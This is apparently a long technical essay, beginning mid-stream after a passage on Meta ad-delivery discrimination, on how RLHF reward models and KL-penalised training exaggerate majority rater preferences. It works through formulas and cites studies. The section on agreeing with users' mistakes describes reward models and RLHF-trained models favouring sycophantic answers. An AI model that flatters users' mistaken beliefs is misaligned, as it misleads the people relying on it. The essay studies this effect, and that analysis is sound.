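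Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the complaint. The complaint relied on research by the campaign group Global Witness, which had advertised real vacancies on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. Facebook showed jobs for electricians and mechanics mostly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location.

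France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar decision in late 2025. It found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to correct the problem. Neither body is a court, and by mid-October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı had reported no fine, appeal or court judgment after either decision.

The US federal case over Meta's delivery of housing ads ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the algorithm broke the law. When the Department of Housing and Urban Development brought its complaint in 2019, Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a role in discrimination. The test with invisible pictures, published the same year, is direct evidence that Facebook's system could skew an audience on its own, though the test did not use housing ads.

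## What a reward model records when groups of raters disagree

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between two answers, whereas an ad platform learns from likes and clicks on individual ads. The reward model's scores don't account for who made each comparison or how much that person cared.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and each rater compares them once. Let d be the score difference r_A − r_B, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) be the chance of choosing A under the Bradley–Terry model. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which here means minimising

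−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p/(1 − p))

A 60% majority produces a score difference of 0.41, a 70% majority 0.85 and a 90% majority 2.20. Applying the logistic function to the difference returns p exactly, so with two answers and enough data, the scores record the size of the majority without enlarging it. Training the policy on those scores enlarges the majority later, when the exponent 1/β takes effect.

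The formula has no term for how strongly raters prefer an answer. If 60% of raters always pick A, d is 0.41 whether they prefer it slightly or passionately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no algorithm can reliably recover this information from comparisons alone. In their proof, A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Raters split evenly between A and B in both populations, so any ranking based on their comparisons is wrong for at least one population.

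The same researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. In comparisons, their mild annoyance counts as much as a poorer student's need to know how to pay for college.

If raters are inconsistent, their choices carry some information about the strength of their preferences, because people with a mild preference waver more. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of raters value A one unit more than B and the rest strongly prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rater in the majority picks A only 73% of the time. If the others prefer B by ten units, they pick it almost every time. Although 70% of raters prefer A, it then wins only 51% of comparisons. The reward model records that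 share accurately and gives A the higher score, even though B is better by 2.3 units on average.

Aouad and colleagues also overstate the problem when they say that pooled training ignores raters with extreme preferences in the limit. In their formula, a rater's weight shrinks towards zero as the rater's preference grows, but the formula multiplies that weight by the preference, which grows as fast as the weight shrinks. The rater's influence therefore levels off instead of vanishing.

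Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured the strength of preferences by asking five raters how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs. In one example, the worse answer was just an error message. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more informative. The stated value of the improvement was nearly fifty times higher in the first example, but a comparison would record one win in each.

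### Two groups and one score

Suppose 700 raters always prefer A and 300 always prefer B. If each makes one comparison, the pooled difference in score between A and B is 0.85, which doesn't match any rater's preference. A thousand people who each chose A 70% of the time would produce the same data, so the score difference is the same for two firmly opposed groups as for one undecided population.

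The score also depends on how many comparisons each group supplies:

| Comparisons from the 700 | Comparisons from the 300 | Choices for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 82% | 1.54 |
| 700 | 300 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 700 | 600 | 54% | 0.15 |
| 700 | 900 | 44% | −0.25 |

Doubling the number of comparisons the smaller group makes always shifts the difference in scores by ln 2, or 0.69, in that group's favour. If each of its raters makes three comparisons, B gets the higher score even though most people prefer A. A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its raters are diligent or well recruited.

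Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real reward models, using two labelling standards in place of two groups of people. They trained one model on labels for helpfulness, one on labels for harmlessness and one on both sets combined. They then compared the models on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4% and the pooled model in 25%.

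Developers can also enlarge a majority before training begins. Suppose they show each of many pairs like A and B to five randomly chosen raters and keep only the majority's verdict. If 70% of raters prefer the A-type answer, it wins about 84% of the verdicts, and the score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.64, an amplification exponent of about 1.9. Training on every individual judgement avoids this, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard practice.

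Even with individual judgements, a trained reward model may not match the formula. Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so the model must infer the size of each majority from similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, often over matters such as length or complexity.

One of their models was trained by regression on combined 1-to-5 ratings. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and only 0.86 points apart when most raters considered them a tie. They report that Bradley–Terry models also treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones, even when trained on every judgement. Real reward models can therefore produce similar score gaps whether raters are divided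 or nearly unanimous.

### How a third answer can reverse the ranking

With three or more answers, a single set of scores may not reproduce the majority preference for every pair. Training then sets the scores so that each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can assign any score to any answer.

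The next table uses their example of three groups of raters who always choose the answer they value more. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that fit the resulting comparisons, with C set to zero.

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
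| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

A has more than twice the average value of B, and 60% of raters prefer A to each of the other answers. The fitted model still gives B the highest score, because 90% of raters prefer B to C. It predicts that 54% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Further training on these scores would favour B, even though most raters prefer A.

This reversal depends on which pairs the raters see. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41. A would also come first if raters compared A with B more than 1.5 times as often as they compared either one with C. Raters could also change the result by lying. If the 60% who like A best said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would win.

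*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. The example fits this description, since 40% of raters place A last, 60% place C last and nobody places B last. But a Borda count uses only the order in which people rank the answers, so it cannot show how strongly they object to one. It can keep a narrow majority's favourite from winning, which is the opposite of amplifying that majority's preference.

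Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers by average value, without reversals, if opinions about every answer vary independently and in the same way around its average, and a mild technical condition holds. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because it would favour people with the most extreme views.

### How much average benefit the scores can lose

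In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit users can lose because of this loss of information. They define a training method's distortion as the highest average benefit any permitted policy could provide, divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the benefit that the best permitted policy would provide.

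Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(c(u_A − u_B)), where u is the rater's value for an answer. c measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If a rater picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, c is about 4.6. They consider one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons.

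When each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^−c)/(1 − e^−c)

which is 2.34 for c = 4.6. Their proof uses a minority with an intense preference. Suppose 19% of raters value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against one another. A provides about 2.3 times as much average benefit as any of them, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it.

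Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in direct comparisons. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 here. That guarantee applies when the policy can move any distance from the reference model. If the policy must stay close, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with c. The scores fit frequently compared pairs best, but the policy may have to choose between answers that raters rarely compared directly. For some ways of selecting the pairs, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

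Distortion does not measure amplification. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B equally strongly, giving everyone A provides the highest average benefit. The distortion is then 1, the best possible value for a single policy, even though only 51% of users prefer A and 100% of the answers are A. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average benefit is not enough to make a system fair.

Ordinary losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Aouad and colleagues simulated raters with personas based on real people, and standard reward learning disagreed with the population's average preferences 12% of the time. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used Nash learning to choose a single mixture of coffees for everyone. For the worst-served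 of six overlapping groups, the best fixed mixture would have provided 1.28 times as much benefit on average as the chosen one.

An equal mixture of the four coffees, with no learning, reduced that ratio to 1.12. Learning from the pooled comparisons raised the population's average benefit but lowered the benefit for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues did not test RLHF. They deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the result probably overstates the loss for a typical group.

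### Comparisons and likes

An ad optimiser avoids the Borda problem because it measures each ad's engagement separately. If the wedding photographer added a third picture, the like rates of the first two would stay the same as long as the same people saw them. Likes also don't measure how much a viewer liked an ad, since a delighted viewer and a mildly pleased one each count once.

But comparisons can reveal slight preferences that likes miss. Suppose raters had to choose between two photographs with the like rates that Sehgal and Svirsky measured, 23.1% for the lighter-skinned one and 20.7% for the other. Many raters would press Like on both pictures or on neither. If those raters chose by tossing a coin, the lighter-skinned photograph would win 51.2% of comparisons, a score difference of only 0.05. If they all leaned slightly towards it, it would win at least 79%, a difference of 1.34 or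 more. The like rates would be the same either way, so a slight preference that many raters share could appear in RLHF data as a large majority while hardly affecting an ad campaign.

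## How optimising the reward multiplies a majority preference

Developers exaggerate a majority preference when they train a policy to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The size of the exaggeration depends mainly on the KL penalty. With two answers and enough comparisons, the reward model's scores do not themselves exaggerate the preference.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

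For any one prompt, developers want the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The left-hand sum is the average reward, and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref.

To find the maximum, consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that back into the developers' objective turns it into

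β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

β ln Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence between π and π* is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so π* is the single best policy. π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

### The power law

For two answers A and B, Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other. If a fraction p of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(p/(1 − p)), and the odds become

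π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent formula, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100.

The table shows how often the best policy gives the majority's answer if the reference model gives both answers equally often.

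| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A β above 1 would shrink the majority instead. At β = 2, an 80% majority would get its answer 67% of the time.

The 51% row shows how the penalty limits the change. At β = 0.1, moving from an even split to 60% raises the average reward by about 0.004 and adds a penalty of about 0.002. Moving all the way to 100% would raise the reward by only 0.02 and add a penalty of 0.069. At β = 0.01, the penalty for moving to 100% is 0.007, so the policy moves almost that far.

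With more than two possible answers, the power applies to the fraction of raters who like each answer best, provided their choices fit a many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. In the imagined survey on income inequality, where the leading policy has 55% support, a β of 0.2 gives that policy 99% of the answers if the reference model initially chooses each policy equally often.

The formula multiplies the preference in the reward model, which may differ from the raters' preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the scores. In the earlier example with three answers, 60% of raters preferred A to B, but the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.14. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, B would make up about 80% of the policy's answers. Majority voting among raters amplifies a majority preference further.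 If developers keep only the majority verdict of five raters on each pair, a 51% majority wins 51.9% of the verdicts, and the policy gives the majority's answer 68% of the time instead of 60%.

### What the reference model contributes

Xiao and colleagues point out that even at β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, the policy still gives A, the minority's choice, 86% of the time. A smaller β gives the raters' preferences more weight, and at β = 0.1 the policy would give B 86% of the time.

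Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability and the trained policy does the same, whatever the raters prefer. When they sampled pairs of answers from real reference models, one answer was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces that make it up, so at an average of 50% per token, ten extra tokens make a text about a thousand times less probable.

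However, that comparison is between two particular texts, and a model can express the same opinion in many different texts. A long answer expressing one opinion may be a thousand times less probable than a short answer expressing the other, even if the model expresses both opinions equally often. A large difference in probability between two texts is therefore weak evidence that a minority's opinion has disappeared.

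If two answers get the same reward, training leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak, both common in practice, the best policy tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer therefore doesn't prove that training amplified anyone's preference for it, because the reference model may have favoured that answer from the start.

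### Training with no penalty

Without a penalty, the model gives the majority's preferred answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%, because always giving the highest-scoring answer maximises the average reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses "preference collapse" for this case, so the term has two meanings in the literature.

The policy does not get there at once. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treat unpenalised training as a bandit problem in which each possible answer is an arm. They derive how the odds between two answers change over time if training follows the exact slope of the average reward. With only two answers, their equation reduces to

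rate of change of ln(odds) = 2 × (r_A − r_B) × π(A) × π(B)

Starting from an even split, an 80% majority's answer would reach 99% about 35 times faster than a 51% majority's. When it did, the 51% majority's answer would be at about 68%. Both would eventually reach 100%, but if developers stopped optimising at that point, the gap would remain.

Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but their equation for two answers gives slower growth. As B becomes rare, the product π(A) × π(B) shrinks, and the odds of A over B eventually grow at a roughly constant rate.

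They also argue that the more common of two equally good answers can pull ahead if there is also a worse answer. Both good answers then gain at its expense, but the more common one gains proportionally more because its updates are larger. If the two good answers are the only ones, neither scores above the average, so the more common one does not pull ahead. Training can therefore widen the gap between two answers even when no rater prefers the more common one, much as Thompson sampling can split a budget unevenly between identical ads.

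Concentration can harm people only if they disagree about the best answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. When the penalty is small, the policy gives almost only the best answers under those weights. Someone who would weight the criteria differently loses nothing if the same answers are still best under their weights, but if a different answer is best, the policy will hardly ever produce it.

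### Which traits become more common

Raters compare whole answers, but the trait that matters to a group may be only one feature of them, such as the dialect they use or the opinion they endorse. Shapira and colleagues give a general condition for such a trait to spread. In the usual notation for β, which is the reciprocal of theirs, training changes the trait's frequency by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

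where g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and Cov is the covariance among the reference model's answers. The trait becomes more common only if it tends to occur in answers with a high value of e^(r/β). An equivalent form resembles the power law:

new odds of the trait = old odds × M₁/M₀

M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the reference model's answers with the trait, and M₀ is the average among those without it.

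Optimising the reward can make a trait more common even if no rater prefers it. If raters like long answers, and the reference model's long answers happen to be in more formal English, formal English will become more common too.

When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that a trait can win most comparisons without having the higher average. Suppose the trait is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and an agreeing answer beats nine of ten possible corrections by 60% to 40% but loses to the tenth by 99% to 1%. It wins 54% of comparisons on average, yet its score is slightly lower than the average correction's, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

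When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a trait that would become rarer under a stronger penalty can become more common. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have some trait. Of these, 90% score 0 and 10% score 1, while every answer without the trait scores 0.3, so answers with the trait score lower on average. At β = 1, the share of answers with the trait falls from 50% to 46%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 99%, because the few answers that score 1 outweigh all the others.

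Shapira and colleagues also argue that a reference model that is already confident is largely safe from this effect, because the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is its original frequency. This argument holds only for weak optimisation. If a trait occurs in one answer in a thousand and adds 1 to the score, training at β = 1 raises its frequency to 0.3%, but the stronger optimisation at β = 0.1 raises it to 96%.

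### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N selection, the reference model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

Suppose again that the reference model gives A and B equally often, and A has the higher score. The user sees B only if all N answers are B, so A's share is

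1 − (1/2)^N

This is 75% for two answers, 94% for four and 99.9% for ten. A 51% majority and an 80% majority produce the same result, because selection depends only on which answer scores higher. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a narrow majority gets a smaller share than a large one.

Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N changes a trait's frequency by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. U measures rank, so doubling every score would change nothing. The highest-scoring answers still decide the outcome when N is large. In the example where a tenth of the answers with a trait score 1, choosing the better of two answers lowers the trait's frequency from 50% to 30%, but choosing the best of 64 raises it to 96%.

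### How this differs from dividing an advertising budget

The best policy in RLHF has the same exponential form as the softmax rule for choosing ads. A good bandit algorithm's exponent grows with the number of views, but in RLHF more comparisons make the estimate of p more accurate and leave the exponent at 1/β.

An ad budget with rising costs is a closer match to reward optimisation, because in both the exponent stays fixed however much data the optimiser has. With an exponent of 10, an ad with 5% better results gets 62% of the money, and an answer with a 51% majority, whose odds are 4% better than even, gets 60% of the probability. The penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same effect as rising costs, but developers choose β, whereas the market determines how fast costs rise.

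A bandit algorithm can also use new likes to correct for an early lead that was due to luck. In standard RLHF, the reward model is fixed while the policy trains, so no new judgements correct it. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers that the wider population likes equally. A 55–45 result is only one standard error from a tie, but at β = 0.1 it would lead the policy to give the winning answer 88% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, a result one standard error from a tie would lead the policy to give the winning answer 55% of the time.

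Some methods do collect new feedback during training. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that in this online setting the loss from learning can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. New feedback can correct a wrong score, but it does not remove the exponent, because the method still moves towards the same penalised optimum.

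A good bandit algorithm reduces the worse ad's share towards zero as the campaign grows, whereas in reward optimisation the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the best policy, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in the sense that no option's probability reaches zero. At β = 0.1, the answer preferred by 20% of raters has a probability of about one in a million.

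### Where the formula stops applying

The power law describes a policy trained to its optimum, but real training often ends sooner. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it, because the policy is still moving towards a distorted target. A limited model may also be unable to represent the optimal policy exactly. The table therefore shows where training is heading, and a real model may fall well short of that point.

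Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and in theory has the same optimum. But Raheja and Pochhi point out that it enforces the KL constraint only at that optimum, not during training, so it can overfit more easily. If a dataset contains a single comparison for each pair, every recorded majority is 100%, and the formula's odds become infinite at any β. Early stopping and what the model has learned from similar pairs keep a real model from going that far.

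The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Zhang and colleagues found reward models that scored disputed pairs much like agreed ones. If such a model gave an answer preferred by 51% of people the score advantage that fits a 70% majority, a policy with β = 0.1 would give that answer 99.98% of the time instead of 60%.

Some training methods deliberately rescale the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this produces a different optimum from standard RLHF. When there are two possible answers with fixed scores, the division cancels the size of the gap between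 them. The policy then responds only to which score is higher, so a 51% majority has the same effect as an 80% one, as in best-of-N selection. If both answers start equally likely and β is 0.04, a default setting in Hugging Face's training library when the paper was written, its equations imply that the higher-scoring answer gets about 98% of the probability when GRPO samples two answers at a time, and 99.96% when it samples very many.

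The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt that reveals something about the user can lead to a different optimum. Suppose 55% of one group prefers A and 55% of another, equally large group prefers B. If the prompt gives no hint of the user's group, the pooled raters are evenly split and training does not change the reference model's odds. If the prompt reveals the group, and the reward model has learned what each group prefers, a policy with β = 0.1 gives each group its own favourite 88% of the time. A ten-point difference in how many people in each group prefer A then becomes a 76-point difference in how often each group is shown A.

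This works like the personalised news feed described earlier, rather than like a majority overruling a minority. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar pattern for opinions. Raters can favour responses that agree with the user on both sides of an issue, and a reward model trained on their choices can then reward agreeing with whichever side the user takes in the prompt.

### When sharpening helps

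A policy that reproduced every split among raters would also reproduce their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that overweighting the majority can be useful when disagreement is random error, because it works like a majority vote. They suggest this may be why their models performed worse when they came too close to proportional representation. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and they cite work attributing much of this disagreement to noise.

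If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, a proportional policy is right 60% of the time, and the best policy at β = 0.1 is right 98% of the time. Few users would want the proportional policy here. But the same exponent reduces accuracy when most raters are wrong. If only 45% recognise the correct answer, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives it 12% of the time.

Sharpening can also hurt when a user can have the model attempt a problem several times. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that requires coordinates, while 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use another method. A proportional policy would have a more than 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, that chance falls to 16%.

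Xiao and colleagues therefore want a model to match the raters' split only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Standard RLHF applies the same β to every prompt, so the value that raises arithmetic accuracy from 60% to 98% also turns a 60–40 split in political opinion into 98–2.

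## What has been measured in trained language models

The power law predicts how often a fully trained model will give each answer. Testing it takes three measurements: how the raters split, how often the model gave each answer before reward training, and how often it did so afterwards. With two answers, the amplification exponent is then

k = (ln(odds after) − ln(odds before)) / ln(raters' odds)

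If 60% of raters prefer an answer and its share rises from 50% to 80%, k is about 3.4. The formula predicts that k is 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1. Two studies from 2026 come close to having all three measurements, because the researchers set the split themselves.

### Experiments with a known split

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, gave sixty simulated raters a bias and measured how far DPO amplified it. The raters compared pairs of chatbot answers, each signed with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Their bias towards the favoured kind of name averaged about 1.0 in log-odds. A rater with that bias, choosing between two equally good answers, picks the one with the favoured name 73% of the time. DPO raised the probability that the model gave to the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%.

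The exponent is therefore about 3, and may be somewhat higher because differences between the raters pull the pooled majority below 73%. The formula gives an exponent of 3 at β = 0.33. At β = 0.1 it would give the favoured names a share of more than 99.99%, so either the penalty was stronger than usual or training stopped before reaching the optimum.

This closely parallels the skin-tone experiment, since neither a name nor a skin tone has anything to do with the quality of what is on offer. But the raters were simulated, so the test shows what DPO does with such a bias, not how common the bias is. Ferrara and colleagues also trained on the judgements of 227 real raters who favoured longer answers, and DPO made the model's answers longer. Nobody knows how much of that preference was bias, because longer answers may also be better.

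Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on US survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often choose different answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most then went through DPO with β = 0.1, GRPO with no KL penalty, or both. Every stage before the last used an even mix of the two groups' answers, so the models usually entered the last stage with little preference for either group.

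The amplification score is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the larger group's, minus that group's share of the training examples. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's answer matches the Democrats' on 85% of questions, the score is 15 points. The table shows averages over the three models and three pairs of groups (by party, education and religion). The highest possible average is 25 points.

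| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The scores count only the model's most probable answer to each question, so they can be positive even when the model's answers are proportional to the examples. Suppose 70% of the examples are Democratic, and a model gives the Democratic answer with a probability of 70% on every question. Its answers are proportional, but the Democratic answer is always the most probable one, so the model scores 30 points of amplification.

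Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. The scores fell, most for SFT, but stayed positive. This version has another problem because it compares the model's probabilities with each group's survey answers. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose option A. A model that learned from 70% Democratic examples and gives option A 70% of the time is further from the Republicans' 40% than the Democrats are. It is therefore scored as completely Democratic, which again counts as 30 points of amplification even though the model copied its training mix exactly.

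The models' confidence is better evidence. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), models trained on an even mix averaged below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. On a question with two options, models with these scores would give the more likely answer at most 79%, about 95% and at least 99% of the time. So SFT left the models fairly uncertain where the examples disagreed, and DPO removed most of that uncertainty.

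The power law may explain why an even mix produced such confident answers. Each question appeared in 25 rewordings. If chance decided which group's answer went with each rewording, more than 40% of questions would have a split of 15 to 10 or wider. At β = 0.1, the formula turns 15 to 10 into 98% to 2%. Chance splits would favour each group equally often, so the model could assign nearly all its probability to one answer on many questions and still favour neither group overall.

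Another experiment supports the formula more directly. Liu and colleagues gave a model a strong party preference, then applied DPO with an even mix of examples. The preference stayed almost the same, as the formula predicts for evenly split raters. Bringing the most partisan models back to balance took a clear majority of opposing examples, which the formula also predicts. At β = 0.1, it requires 61% opposing examples for a model that gives its preferred answer 99% of the time, and 67% for one that does so 99.9% of the time.

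The GRPO results fit less well. With no penalty, the model should eventually give only the majority's answer, but the two kinds of training that ended in GRPO had the lowest scores on covered questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that training stalled. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, the eight answers that GRPO sampled for each prompt would all agree in 92% of cases, and without differences in reward the model has almost nothing to learn from. An already confident model can therefore stop far from the predicted endpoint.

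The imbalance also shrank on questions the training had not covered. The models still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the examples. A developer's examples can cover only a small part of what users ask, so results on covered questions probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

The results also changed when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as many current models do. The share of questions on which they sided with a group then roughly matched that group's share of the examples. However, each model reasoned through each question only once, choosing the most probable next token at every step. The experiment therefore does not show whether, over repeated attempts at the same question, a model would give the minority's answer in proportion to the minority's share of the examples or never give it.

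### Agreeing with users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models instead of measuring how raters split. Their prompts were factual questions with a user's opinion added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

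Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models, so correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. Agreement may not be the only reason the agreeing answers scored higher where they did. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two sets of answers, and one set of instructions told the model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong. The agreeing answers may therefore have sounded warmer or more assured, and the comparison does not control for tone or length. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, so it contained no mistake to correct.

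The researchers then tested whether these scores predict the effect of optimisation by applying best-of-N selection to a supervised model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the prompts where it favoured correction. The way the prompts were sorted did not guarantee this result, because the answers used to sort them came from other models. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test gives little evidence about whether human raters would have chosen the same way.

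Shapira and colleagues also compared the supervised model with a public version that had gone through RLHF, and found the RLHF version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. That is the predicted direction if its reward favoured agreement, but the three reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The two results could be consistent if a few rewards for agreement were large, or if the reward model used in training differed from those three. They designed the experiment to test the direction of change, so it does not provide an exponent.

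### Distance from the reward model

Xiao and colleagues measured how far two models were from their reward models' preferences after standard RLHF. For each prompt, they sampled two answers and compared how the trained model divided its probability between them with the division implied by the reward model's scores under the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the average KL divergence between the two divisions, which is zero when they match exactly.

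| β | Llama-2-7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.17 |

These distances are too large for amplification to explain. A model that exaggerated the reward model's preferences as much as possible would always give the higher-scoring answer. Its divergence would be greatest when the reward model was almost indifferent, at about 0.69 (ln 2). An average above 0.69 means that the trained models often leaned towards the lower-scoring answer.

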